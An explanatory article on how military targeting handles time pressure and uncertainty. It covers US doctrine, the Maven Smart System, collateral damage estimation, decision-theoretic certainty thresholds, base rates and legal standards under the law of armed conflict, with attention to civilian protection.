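# Time pressure and uncertainty in military AI targeting

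## What does a targeting decision involve, and how much time does it allow?

Targeting means choosing what to attack, in what order, and with which weapon or other means. The central official account for the US armed forces is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a doctrine manual for operations involving more than one service. The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for attack or other action. A bridge, a radar or a person can be a target.

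Machines now do much of this work. Software searches drone video and satellite images for military objects, proposes targets and suggests weapons for them. Some air defence systems can fire at an incoming missile without waiting for a person's approval. Nearly all of these systems use incomplete information, and many must produce results quickly. The harm an error does depends largely on where in the process it happens and how long people have to catch it.

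### One target, from detection to assessment

The US targeting cycle has six phases. First, a commander sets objectives and guidance, including the criteria for identifying targets. Staff then develop and rank candidate targets, analysts compare the available weapons and other capabilities, and the commander decides and assigns forces. In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the attack. In the sixth, assessors judge what it achieved, and their findings inform the next cycle. The phases can overlap. For targets that appear during operations, the fifth phase contains a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

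Suppose a drone films a farm track where a truck-mounted missile launcher stands under the trees. In the first step, detection, a recognition program trained on hand-labelled images draws a box around the shape and marks it as a probable launcher. A machine can do this alone, but many of the candidates it marks turn out to be lorries or farm machinery.

Analysts next try to identify the vehicle by comparing the drone image with radar, intercepted signals and older pictures of the same track. Software can match these records, estimate the vehicle's position, follow it if it drives off and attach a confidence score to the label. In an advisory system, a person still has to judge whether the evidence amounts to positive identification, the required degree of certainty that the object is a lawful military target. Allies differ on where in the process that judgement belongs. Italy's reservation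 to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) places positive identification in the execution phase only for fast-moving cases, at the "fix" step.

The legal and collateral damage review comes next. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a later edition, each regional command keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as medical, religious and educational sites. A program can instantly check the launcher's coordinates against the list, map the area that a given bomb would endanger and look up how many people probably live there. A military lawyer advises on the result, and the commander decides whether the expected harm is acceptable.

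Whoever holds the delegated authority must approve the attack. At this stage, a machine can assemble the file, recommend an aircraft and a munition, and pass on the order once a person has given it. During the attack, the weapon's guidance may keep correcting its aim as the launcher moves, but the time since the decision to attack keeps increasing until the weapon arrives.

The final step is to assess the strike. Software can compare images from before and after, and analysts decide what the changes mean. Assessment will reveal a mistaken identity only if someone looks for it. An assessor who checks only whether the vehicle burned can correctly confirm that it did without noticing that it was a milk tanker.

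### Three clocks

The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort attacks chiefly by timing, so the same launcher could fall into either of their two categories.

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about and have scheduled or prepared for. It can take from hours, when planners are working on the next day's schedule, to years. Regional commands maintain target databases and folders before hostilities begin, and a building may stay in one of them for years.

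Dynamic targeting deals with targets that planners did not select for the current cycle, either because they ranked too low or because nobody knew they were there. It usually takes place within the current 24-hour execution period, and the decision may take hours or minutes. According to the trade publication DefenseScoop (2026), American software has cut the time between sensing a target and shooting at it "from hours to minutes or less".

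Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap. Staff plan an attack on an "on-call" target in advance without fixing a time, so the planning is deliberate but the execution is usually dynamic. The Joint Chiefs apply the same general standards of diligence to both categories, but accept that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail at the time of the attack. The Joint Chiefs consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Under time pressure, the formal standard therefore stays the same, but staff can meet it with less evidence.

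In air and missile defence, the time available depends on how far away the defender's radar can detect the incoming weapon and how fast that weapon flies. The distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see a low-flying object is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the object's heights in metres. A ship's radar 25 metres above the water can first see a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 100 seconds. At three times that speed, it arrives in 33. In that time, the crew must detect and identify the missile and decide to fire, and the interceptor must reach it. If a radar detects a ballistic missile early in its flight, the crew may have several minutes.

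Delay therefore has different consequences on each of the three timescales. A planner who doubts a database entry can usually ask for a fresh image, but for a crew under missile attack, waiting for certainty amounts to deciding not to fire.

### Advice, autonomy and the Maven Smart System

Two kinds of system operate within these time limits. A decision support system gives a person information or recommendations but does not itself release a weapon, so the person approves an attack on a specific target, such as a launcher beside a track. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further human action. The person approves a type of target in advance, within some area and period, and the system selects the specific targets. An operator may supervise the system and be able to veto an attack, but may have only a few seconds to do so against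 the 100-second missile.

The division between supporting a decision and making one is clear on paper but less so when staff are busy. A person with ten seconds to review a recommendation checks it less thoroughly than a staff that debates it for a week, and hurried people may accept a machine's wrong advice (automation bias). Even when a system is labelled "decision support" and a person holds the authority, that person may have little time to exercise judgement.

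The most widely used American example is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the system from Maven ATR (automatic target recognition), though news reports often conflate them. Maven ATR is one of many data feeds into the Maven Smart System, a platform that gives users a graphical interface for intelligence and targeting. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, the inputs include satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports. The system can use these to pick out possible targets such as vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles.

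Maven also displays the data on shared maps, tracks targets and recommends available weapons, DefenseScoop reported. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a demonstration that it replaced the eight or nine systems that decision-makers used to consult every day with one display. In September, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) described how Maven has since spread beyond targeting. Palantir says that the software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Reuters. By that description, Maven is a decision support system.

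*Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported in March that the military uses Maven in every combatant command. That month, the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Much of that growth came with the war against Iran, in which American forces used the system to help strike thousands of targets.

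The claims about speed come mostly from officials and from demonstrations at the vendor's own events. At one of these demonstrations, Stanley said the process he had just shown used to take hours. That may well be true, but the speed at which targets move through the system doesn't show how often it identifies them correctly.

### Where the doubt comes from

A confidence score of, say, 90% can hide several quite different kinds of ignorance, and they respond differently to more time or more data.

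Sensor noise is the most tractable. Cameras blur, radars return clutter and coordinates carry error. The Joint Chiefs of Staff quantify part of this in their 2015 instruction. Target location error (TLE90) is the radius within which the true position lies 90% of the time, delivery error (CE90) is the radius within which 90% of munitions land, and the total combines them:

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

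With a location error of 8 metres and a delivery error of 6 metres, the total error is 10 metres. Better sensors or repeated looks can reduce the location error. The formula covers only position, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the coordinates are for the wrong building.

Old data becomes less reliable the longer a decision waits. A warehouse that held rockets in spring may hold refugees by autumn. Combining many feeds into one map can make this harder to notice, because a two-minute-old image and a two-year-old database entry may look equally current. Unless the software displays the age of each item, the user has to know to ask how old it is.

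Opponents create uncertainty deliberately by building decoys that look like launchers and hiding real launchers among lorries. A different kind of sensor helps more than further data from the same one, which may only increase confidence in the error because the opponent designed the decoy to fool that sensor.

Sensors cannot observe intent directly. A radar can measure an aircraft's height, speed and heading very precisely without showing whether the pilot means to attack. Similarly, seeing a man dig beside a road does not establish why he is digging. This doubt matters most in self-defence, where the right to fire can depend on a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

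Doubt about who is near the target lasts until impact, even when the identification is perfect. A vehicle moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 400 metres during a 30-second weapon flight, which could take it from an empty field to a market.

People interpret all of this and add errors of their own. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article on international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict), points out that commanders and lawyers rely heavily on intelligence assessments when they judge whether an attack is lawful. Those who do not understand the weaknesses of such assessments, or the common cognitive biases of analysts, may put too much weight on a vague or mistaken one. Commanders and lawyers may place the same trust in a machine's output when it becomes part of this process.

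### The legal duties

The law sets out duties for people who must act without certainty. The main text is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution as law.

The principle of distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. Because the test depends on the circumstances at the time, a building that was a military objective when it was photographed may no longer be one when it is struck.

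The Protocol also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. A similar presumption covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The Protocol does not set a percentage at which doubt begins.

Next, those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, so the precautions the law requires depend partly on how much time is available. For example, a second satellite pass may be feasible for a planner who has a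 week but not for a crew that has a minute.

Even when the target is beyond dispute, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, observe that abstract discussions tend to treat the required certainty as a single threshold at which one is "certain enough" to confirm the target or to count a harm in the comparison.

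### Positive identification and collateral damage estimation

Under the 2015 instruction by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, someone must answer five questions based on these duties before any attack. Has the force positively identified the target? Are there protected people, objects or hazards within the weapon's effects? Could a different weapon or method reduce the damage and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties are likely? Would the harm be excessive compared with the expected advantage, or does the decision need to go to a higher level of command?

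The first question, about positive identification, must be settled before the collateral damage estimate begins. Combatant commands set their own processes and requirements for positive identification. The 2015 edition reworded the question to make clear that answering it is not primarily the job of the collateral damage analyst, who starts from an identification someone else has made.

The estimate has up to five levels. At each level, the analyst looks up a collateral effects radius in a table and uses it to draw a hazard area around the target. The radius is a distance that combines the weapon's dominant effects with its total error. If no civilian object lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the attack may go ahead under that level's restrictions. If one does, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves up a level, where tighter limits on weapon, fuze or angle of attack may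 shrink the area. Levels 1 to 3 keep the chance of a serious wound below 10% for an unprotected person standing in the open. Level 4 keeps structural damage to neighbouring buildings below 1%. The restrictions at each level can also raise the risk to the attacker's own forces and to the mission.

Level 5 estimates casualties using population density tables. In the 2015 version, the analyst compared the estimate with a casualty cutoff value from the rules of engagement, and if the estimate was higher, the decision went to a higher authority. The Pentagon removed that value from its doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the paper that without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon responds that its estimation process is rigorous and that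 it keeps updating the method with data from weapons and strikes.

According to the instruction, the method assumes that weapons work as designed. It does not account for secondary explosions, or for passing cars, pedestrians or other civilians whose presence nobody could reasonably predict. When time is short, a forward observer, an air controller or the aircrew may make a "field" estimate, typically by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this a degraded mode that can increase risk. They also say that an estimate should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a legal target.

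A footnote to the first of the five questions may be the most important line in the document. It records operational feedback that most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification. The footnote offers no figures or cases, so it is weak evidence for any particular proportion. But it fits the structure of the method. If *p* is the probability that the identification is right, *C* the civilian harm when it is right and *W* the harm when it is wrong, then:

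expected civilian harm = *p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

Collateral damage estimation supplies *C*, the expected casualties if the target is correctly identified. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of correct identification, *p*, is 0.95, that *C* is one, and that *W*, the expected casualties if the identification is wrong, is ten. The analyst reports one casualty, but the expected number is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. The extra 0.45 comes entirely from the chance of having the wrong target.

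### Two ways to be wrong

Any decision to attack or hold fire can therefore turn out in four ways.

| | The force attacks | The force holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Lawful target or real threat** | Correct engagement | Miss |
| **Not a lawful target** | Wrongful attack | Correct restraint |

A wrongful attack is an attack on a person or object mistaken for a lawful target. The term does not imply that anyone broke the law, since an attacker can take every feasible precaution and still be wrong. A miss is a failure to recognise or engage a real target or threat, not a bomb that lands wide.

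Civilian deaths can occur in either cell of the left-hand column. Civilians killed near a correctly identified launcher are collateral damage, which is governed by proportionality. Civilians killed in a family car mistaken for a launcher are victims of a wrongful attack, and no collateral estimate will have counted them because they were classed as the target.

A recognition program's false alarm leads to a wrongful attack only if it survives identification, review and approval, and the time available largely determines how thorough those checks can be. The consequences of missing a real target also vary with the time available. In deliberate targeting, a missed warehouse will often still be there the next day. A launcher that drives away may fire on someone the next day, and an incoming anti-ship missile can kill a crew that hesitates to engage it.

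## How certain must a decision-maker be before an attack?

How certain a person must be before attacking depends on how bad it would be to attack by mistake and how bad it would be to hold fire by mistake. If an attack might kill a family in a car and holding fire would at worst let one launcher escape, the evidence that the target is a launcher should be very strong. Much weaker evidence may be enough when the object on the radar could be a missile about to hit a ship. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, expresses this as a formula.

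### The cost-based threshold

Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that the object is a lawful target. Let C_w be the cost of a wrongful attack and C_m the cost of a miss, each compared with the correct decision. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_w. Holding fire is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × C_m. Attacking has the lower expected cost when

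(1 − *p*) × C_w < *p* × C_m

which rearranges to

*p* > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

The threshold for attacking depends only on how bad a wrongful attack is relative to a miss, meaning a failure to attack a real target. If a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad, as it may be with an incoming missile, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The crew should then fire even at an object that is probably harmless, as long as the chance that it is a missile is above 9%.

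That last result depends heavily on what the object is if it isn't a missile. Shooting at a bird or a piece of debris wastes an interceptor. But if the alternative is an airliner with 300 people aboard, and the ship has a crew of 300, either mistake could kill about the same number of people, and the threshold returns to roughly 50%. Where several harmless explanations remain, C_w is the average loss across them, weighted by their probabilities. The threshold for air defence can therefore vary even for the same ship on the same day.

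The harm from a miss, C_m, must also be net of collateral damage. If destroying a launcher would save five lives on average but also kill one bystander, holding fire causes a net loss of four lives. As the collateral damage rises towards the benefit of the attack, C_m approaches zero and the threshold approaches 100%. If the collateral damage exceeds the benefit, no degree of certainty about the target justifies the attack.

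The military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss propose a very similar rule for deciding whether an uncertain target is a military objective. It would allow an attack when the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by the probability of causing it. The probability of achieving the desired effect depends on the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon destroys what it hits, and the strength of the link between that destruction and the result the commander wants.

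If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a real target and a mistaken one, that chance cancels out, and the rule becomes the threshold above, except that C_m is now the value of the desired effect multiplied by the strength of the link. Suppose the target is an insurgent leader in a house, disrupting the group is worth 10 units, and killing the wrong people does 10 units of harm. If the leader's death would certainly disrupt the group, the threshold is 50%. If a deputy would probably take over within days and the strength of the link is only 0.2, the threshold rises to 83%.

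The chance of destruction affects how certain a planner must be when it differs between the intended target and a mistaken one. A planner who mistakes an ordinary building for a hardened bunker will choose a heavy weapon, which is more likely to destroy the building than a bunker. If the weapon has a 100% chance of destroying the building but a 50% chance of destroying a bunker, the required certainty that the target is a bunker rises from 50% to 67%.

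Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formulas mechanically, since nobody can put an exact value on the effect of an attack. They offer the formulas as a way to see how the considerations relate to each other. The rule also compares attacking now with never attacking, so it leaves out the option of waiting for more information.

### Why the same alarm can mean different things

The threshold applies to the probability that a particular object is a target. Calculating that probability requires both the detector's accuracy figures and the base rate, which is the share of examined objects that really are targets.

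Suppose a detector flags 90% of real targets (its sensitivity) and 10% of everything else (its false alarm rate). It examines 1,000 vehicles in each of two areas.

| | Area where 20% are targets | Area where 2% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 200 | 20 |
| Real targets flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are targets | 69% | 16% |

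The software and its error rates are the same in both areas. A flagged vehicle in the first area is more likely than not to be a target, but about five out of six flagged vehicles in the second are something else, because the software has many more ordinary vehicles to flag by mistake there. In both areas, the probability that a flagged vehicle is a target is well below a 95% threshold.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how much more evidence a user would need. In terms of odds, it is:

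odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the object is a target divided by the chance of seeing it if the object is not. For this detector it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 20% of vehicles are targets, the starting odds are 1 to 4. A second sensor of the same quality, making independent errors, would raise the combined ratio to 81 and the certainty to just over 95% if it also indicated a target. If 2% of vehicles are targets, two such sensors in agreement would give only 62% certainty, and three would give 94%.

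The assumption that sources are independent is hard to satisfy. An inflatable launcher may fool two cameras at once, in which case the second adds almost no information. Two intelligence reports may also come from the same informant. In either case, multiplying the likelihood ratios would produce unjustifiably high certainty.

Base rates also affect the accuracy of the confidence scores that software displays. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the software is right, so that, for example, claims made at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. A score calibrated on vehicles near a front line, where many are military, will generally be too high in a city where few are, even if the image-recognition program is working as before.

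The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed a legal scheme that partly reflects this arithmetic. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, Corn would require relatively little information before an attack on military personnel or equipment during fighting against a conventional army. He would require more for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and still more for civilians who may be taking part in hostilities. This makes sense partly because a vehicle in an enemy armoured column is very probably a target before anyone looks at it closely. If 90% of the vehicles there are targets, one alarm from the detector above raises the certainty to nearly 99%.

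### Capping one error instead of pricing both

Many people would refuse to say how many missed launchers equal one dead family. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published a method that doesn't require an answer. The user first sets a maximum false alarm rate, such as mistaking one in a hundred harmless objects for a target. The user then chooses the decision rule that detects the most real targets within that limit.

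Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule is to act whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a fixed cut-off. The cost-based rule takes the same form, since it amounts to attacking when

likelihood ratio > (C_w / C_m) × (odds against a target before the evidence)

The cost-based method sets the cut-off using the base rate and the weight given to each type of error, whereas the Neyman–Pearson method sets it from a cap on the rate of one type of error, without using the base rate or those weights.

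Leaving out the base rate makes the method easier to apply, but it can produce odd results. Suppose that a cap on the false alarm rate leads to a cut-off of 80. Where 20% of objects are targets, the odds against a target are 4 to 1, and someone would choose this cut-off if they thought a wrongful attack was 20 times as bad as a miss. Where 2% are targets, the odds against are 49 to 1, and the same cut-off implies that a wrongful attack is only 1.6 times as bad. A force that carries its approved false alarm rate from the first area to the second has in effect, without anyone deciding to, given a wrongful attack less than a tenth of its earlier weight relative to a miss.

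A false alarm cap also limits the share of harmless objects that the system flags, not the share of its flags that are wrong. Both areas above have a false alarm rate of 10%, but 31% of flags are wrong in one and 84% in the other. Even a rate of 0.1% produces 1,000 false alarms over a million civilian vehicles.

The American method for estimating collateral damage similarly caps one risk and has planners choose the best weapons and tactics within that limit. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff set the limit at a 10% chance of a serious wound. The limit does not cover the risk of attacking the wrong target.

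### Rare disasters and average harm

The threshold rule is based on average harm, but two policies with the same average can differ in a way that most people would care about. Suppose each use of policy A has a 1% chance of killing 10 civilians, and each use of policy B has a 0.05% chance of killing 200. Both kill an average of 0.1 civilians per use, so the rule rates them equally.

Conditional value at risk, a measure that banks and insurers use for large losses, can distinguish the two policies. It is the average loss in a chosen share of cases, counted from the worst. In the worst 1% of uses, policy A kills 10 people every time, so the average is 10 deaths. Under policy B, one in twenty of these uses is a disaster that kills 200 people and the rest kill nobody, so the average is also 10. In the worst 0.1% of uses, policy A still averages 10 deaths, but half of policy B's uses are disasters,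 so it averages 100.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deaths per use | 1% | 0.05% |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 | 200 |
| Average deaths per use | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average deaths in the worst 1% of uses | 10 | 10 |
| Average deaths in the worst 0.1% of uses | 10 | 100 |

The measure therefore depends on what share of the worst cases a regulator chooses to examine, and that choice can't be settled mathematically. A regulator who looked at the worst 1% would see no difference between the policies, but would reject B after looking at the worst 0.1%. The figure also becomes harder to estimate as the cases get rarer. For example, policy B has a 61% chance of killing nobody in 1,000 uses.

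Two hundred deaths in one strike may widen a war or break up an alliance, so they may do more harm than twenty separate strikes that kill ten each. That is a good reason to give extra weight to the tail, but the extra harm could simply be included in C_w. A person who gives the tail extra weight for its own sake has to accept more deaths overall. Suppose policy A had a 1.2% chance, rather than 1%, of killing 10 people. Choosing it over B would still avoid the possibility of 200 deaths at once, but over 10,000 uses it would kill about 200 more people on average. Whether avoiding that possibility justifies the additional deaths is a moral question, and the victims of the smaller strikes would have reason to object.

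### Worst cases and hard limits

A worst-case rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst possible result is least bad. This works badly for a single decision to attack or hold fire. The rule forbids an attack even at 99.9% certainty if a wrongful attack is 20 times as bad as a miss, and it requires the crew to fire even at 0.1% certainty if a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful attack.

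Under a milder version, the decision-maker compares the worst expected result of each choice within a plausible range of probabilities. Suppose that analysts put the chance of a lawful target at 96%, but think the true figure could be anywhere from 90% to 99%. If a wrongful attack counts as a loss of 20 and failing to attack a lawful target as a loss of 1, the best estimate favours attacking, with an expected loss of 0.8 against 0.96 for holding fire. At the unfavourable end of the range for each choice, the expected loss is 2 for attacking and 0.99 for holding fire, so the rule favours holding fire. With an incoming missile, the same rule often favours shooting, because the worst case is holding fire against a real missile.

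Some calculations of weapon effects assume the worst case. In the 2009 edition of their collateral damage instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff used a worst-case radius for the spread of bomblets from cluster munitions. They also rounded hazard distances up, partly to keep the results conservative.

Hard constraints rule out an option regardless of its expected benefit. The same edition required commands to ensure that the imagery behind an estimate was no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Such constraints are easy to check and hard to argue away under pressure, but they may conflict. If a radar track has a 50% chance of being a missile, a crew can't obey both "never fire below 95% certainty" and "never let a possible missile through".

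### What do the legal and military standards require?

Official standards mostly express the required certainty in words. In American practice, the standard for positive identification is "reasonable certainty". *Just Security's “Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*, an analysis on a national security law website, notes that Israel used the same phrase for its own standard in the 2014 Gaza conflict. The analysis treats the phrase as a sliding scale that, depending on the circumstances, can mean something like the civil courts' "clear and convincing evidence" or something closer to the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt".

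The certainty required depends chiefly on time, information and danger. A senior commander with weeks to prepare, several chances to strike and no troops at risk should be close to certain, while a small-unit leader under fire may act on much less. Lieutenant Colonel John Merriam, an army lawyer quoted in Just Security, goes further and argues that reasonableness does not correspond to any specific amount of evidence. Schmitt and Schauss agree that the word "positive" misleads soldiers by suggesting a fixed threshold.

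In 2013 the Obama administration adopted a stricter policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no non-combatants would be killed or injured. The first Trump administration reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" but kept "near certainty" for avoiding harm to non-combatants.

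What a decision-maker must be certain of matters as much as how certain they must be. Just Security's analysis points out that the requirement about presence did not cover the earlier judgement that the person was a lawful target. An official could be nearly certain that a particular man was in the house and much less sure that he was a fighter. Even when an official is highly certain of each judgement, the chance that all of them are correct can be lower. If there is a 95% chance of each of three independent conditions, that the man is a fighter, that he is in the house and that nobody else is there, the chance that all three hold is about 86%.

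Other formulations are just as unclear about how certain a decision-maker must be. Under British doctrine, as quoted by Schmitt and Schauss, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only where there is "substantial doubt", and this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The diplomats who drafted the 1977 Protocol debated how much doubt should be enough to protect a person from attack, but did not settle the question. There is broad agreement only that speculation is not enough to justify an attack.

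The official guidance closest to the cost-based threshold comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which monitors and promotes the law of armed conflict. Its 2009 guidance ties the required certainty to the intelligence available, the urgency of the situation, and the harm an erroneous decision would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Harm to the forces belongs in C_m and harm to protected people in C_w. The guidance doesn't say how to weigh these harms, so the commander must judge the ratio between C_m and C_w.

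Courts and lawyers judge commanders by the "reasonable commander" standard. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* stresses how much discretion it leaves. One reasonable commander might think a wrongful attack is four times as bad as failing to attack a lawful target, and so require 80% certainty. Another might think it is 19 times as bad and require 95%. Both views could meet the standard, though extreme ratios would not.

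Casualty limits do use numbers, but they don't set how certain a decision-maker must be. The casualty cut-off value that the Pentagon dropped in 2018 determined who had to approve an attack and did not by itself forbid any. Dorsey reports that American allies also used such values in the coalition campaign against the Islamic State. The American limit was also somewhat negotiable. According to Defense Daily, General Lloyd Austin, who later became defense secretary, was known to give flexibility to commanders who wanted to strike but were constrained by the value.

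The cut-off applied to an estimate of average harm, so it treated a strike expected to kill four people every time the same as one with a 2% chance of killing 200, since both average four deaths.

### Which rules are in use?

Official documents show that armed forces use caps on weapon effects, worst-case allowances, hard constraints and casualty cut-offs. The details of current American practice are largely secret. According to Defense Daily, the combatant commands work from a later, classified edition of the collateral damage instruction. In the 2009 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff left the thresholds for each operation to its rules of engagement and to guidance from the President and the Secretary of Defense.

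European institutions have comparable methods. A military document from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS, 2015) includes an annex on collateral damage estimation. France's joint doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014) presented its own method as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework. Under that description, a French commander could exceed an estimate as long as the attack remained lawful.

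The explicit cost ratio, by contrast, comes from an inequality that Schmitt and Schauss published to start a discussion. Corn's tiers are also a scholar's proposal. Statisticians routinely use Neyman–Pearson tests, and radar engineers use them to set detection thresholds, but deciding that a radar echo is real is a much smaller step than deciding to attack its source. None of the official standards above caps the rate of misidentification or measures harm by conditional value at risk. As far as the public record shows, both remain research ideas for attack decisions.

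### The case for and against numbers

The best argument for stating numbers is that software already contains them. A program that recommends an attack above some confidence score implies a ratio of C_w to C_m, whether or not anyone discussed it. If the threshold is *t*, that ratio is *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Threshold for recommending an attack | Implied cost of a wrongful attack, relative to a miss |
|---|---|
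| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a set of observations published with a report on military decision support, gives an example of the output militaries hope to get, in which a system reports 85% confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends long-range artillery. If the 85% is well calibrated, that recommendation makes sense only if hitting the wrong vehicle is less than about 5.7 times as bad as letting a tank go. A commander may well accept that assumption when the nearest civilians are far away but reject it on a road full of refugees. Unless the designers state the ratio, the commander cannot tell that the recommendation depends on such an assumption.

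Stating probabilities as numbers also exposes misunderstandings. Under the American intelligence community's analytic standards, "likely" can mean a probability as low as 55%. An analyst who calls a house "likely" to be a command post may mean just over 50%, while the officer who hears it may think of about 90%. If wrongly attacking the house is judged 20 times as bad as wrongly sparing it, 55% is far too low to justify an attack.

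Stated estimates can also be checked against results. An expert quoted by Defense Daily argued that if American planners systematically underestimate civilian casualties, they could correct this by recalibrating the process, and that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom. A phrase like "reasonable certainty" would be hard to check and correct in this way. But checking requires someone to investigate strikes afterwards, including those that seemed to go well. Holewinski's argument that casualty values force a discussion also applies to cost ratios.

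Dorsey opposes using a fixed number because the law requires a separate judgement of proportionality for each attack, and she thinks such a number encourages commanders to replace that judgement with a calculation. A commander who sees an early estimate of "three casualties" may also adjust it too little when new information arrives. Dorsey worries that people who work with such figures all day come to see civilians as data points, and that artificial intelligence will spread this habit because it works quickly and at scale.

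These risks are plausible, but Dorsey supports them with legal and psychological arguments, not a comparison of strikes planned with and without a numerical limit. Commanders can also anchor on a verbal estimate, and "low collateral damage" may discourage questions even more than a figure would. Dorsey also argues that algorithmic systems cannot cope with ambiguity because their processing is deterministic. This is too sweeping, since the ICRC observes that machine-learning systems work with probabilities. The more serious problem is that these probabilities may be wrong in conditions unlike those of the training data, and a wrong estimate can be more persuasive when it is precise.

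In a 2009 instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told analysts and commanders that collateral damage estimation is "not an exact science" and does not predict the actual outcome of an attack. They also required that the commander be told about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind any measures to reduce damage. A range such as 70% to 95%, with the reasons for it, would convey that uncertainty better than a single figure of 85%.

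The ICRC accepts computer analysis as an aid to these decisions but objects to treating a technical indicator as the legal judgement itself. It also considers reliance on a single system's output unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. This position is compatible with barring software from making recommendations below a numerical threshold, as long as a person must still decide every case above it.

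### May civilian harm have a price at all?

Some critics object to a rule that weighs the expected harm of attacking against that of holding fire, even if all its numbers are right. *Killing in the Fog of War* (Haque 2012) argues that this rule alone would allow soldiers to kill people who are probably, or even almost certainly, civilians. For example, if letting an attacker escape is ten times as bad as killing an innocent person, the rule permits attacking someone who is 90% likely to be innocent.

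Giving more weight to the harm of a wrongful attack doesn't remove the problem, because a large enough threat will always outweigh it. Haque therefore requires, at a minimum, that a soldier reasonably believe the person is a combatant. Without that belief, the soldier may not attack, whatever the military benefit. In a later version of the theory, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and must also be substantial enough to support a belief of any kind. Three weak rumours that someone is a combatant, with no evidence to the contrary, might meet the first condition but not the second.

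Above this minimum, the required certainty depends on the harm that mistakenly attacking or mistakenly holding fire would cause, but Haque holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone else from killing one. If three armed men pose no immediate threat, soldiers need the highest level of conviction that the men are insurgents before attacking. A lower level is enough if the men seem about to attack a similar number of people, and the minimum applies when many more lives are at stake. Haque also requires soldiers to take whatever risk is necessary to reach the certainty they need, or else hold their fire.

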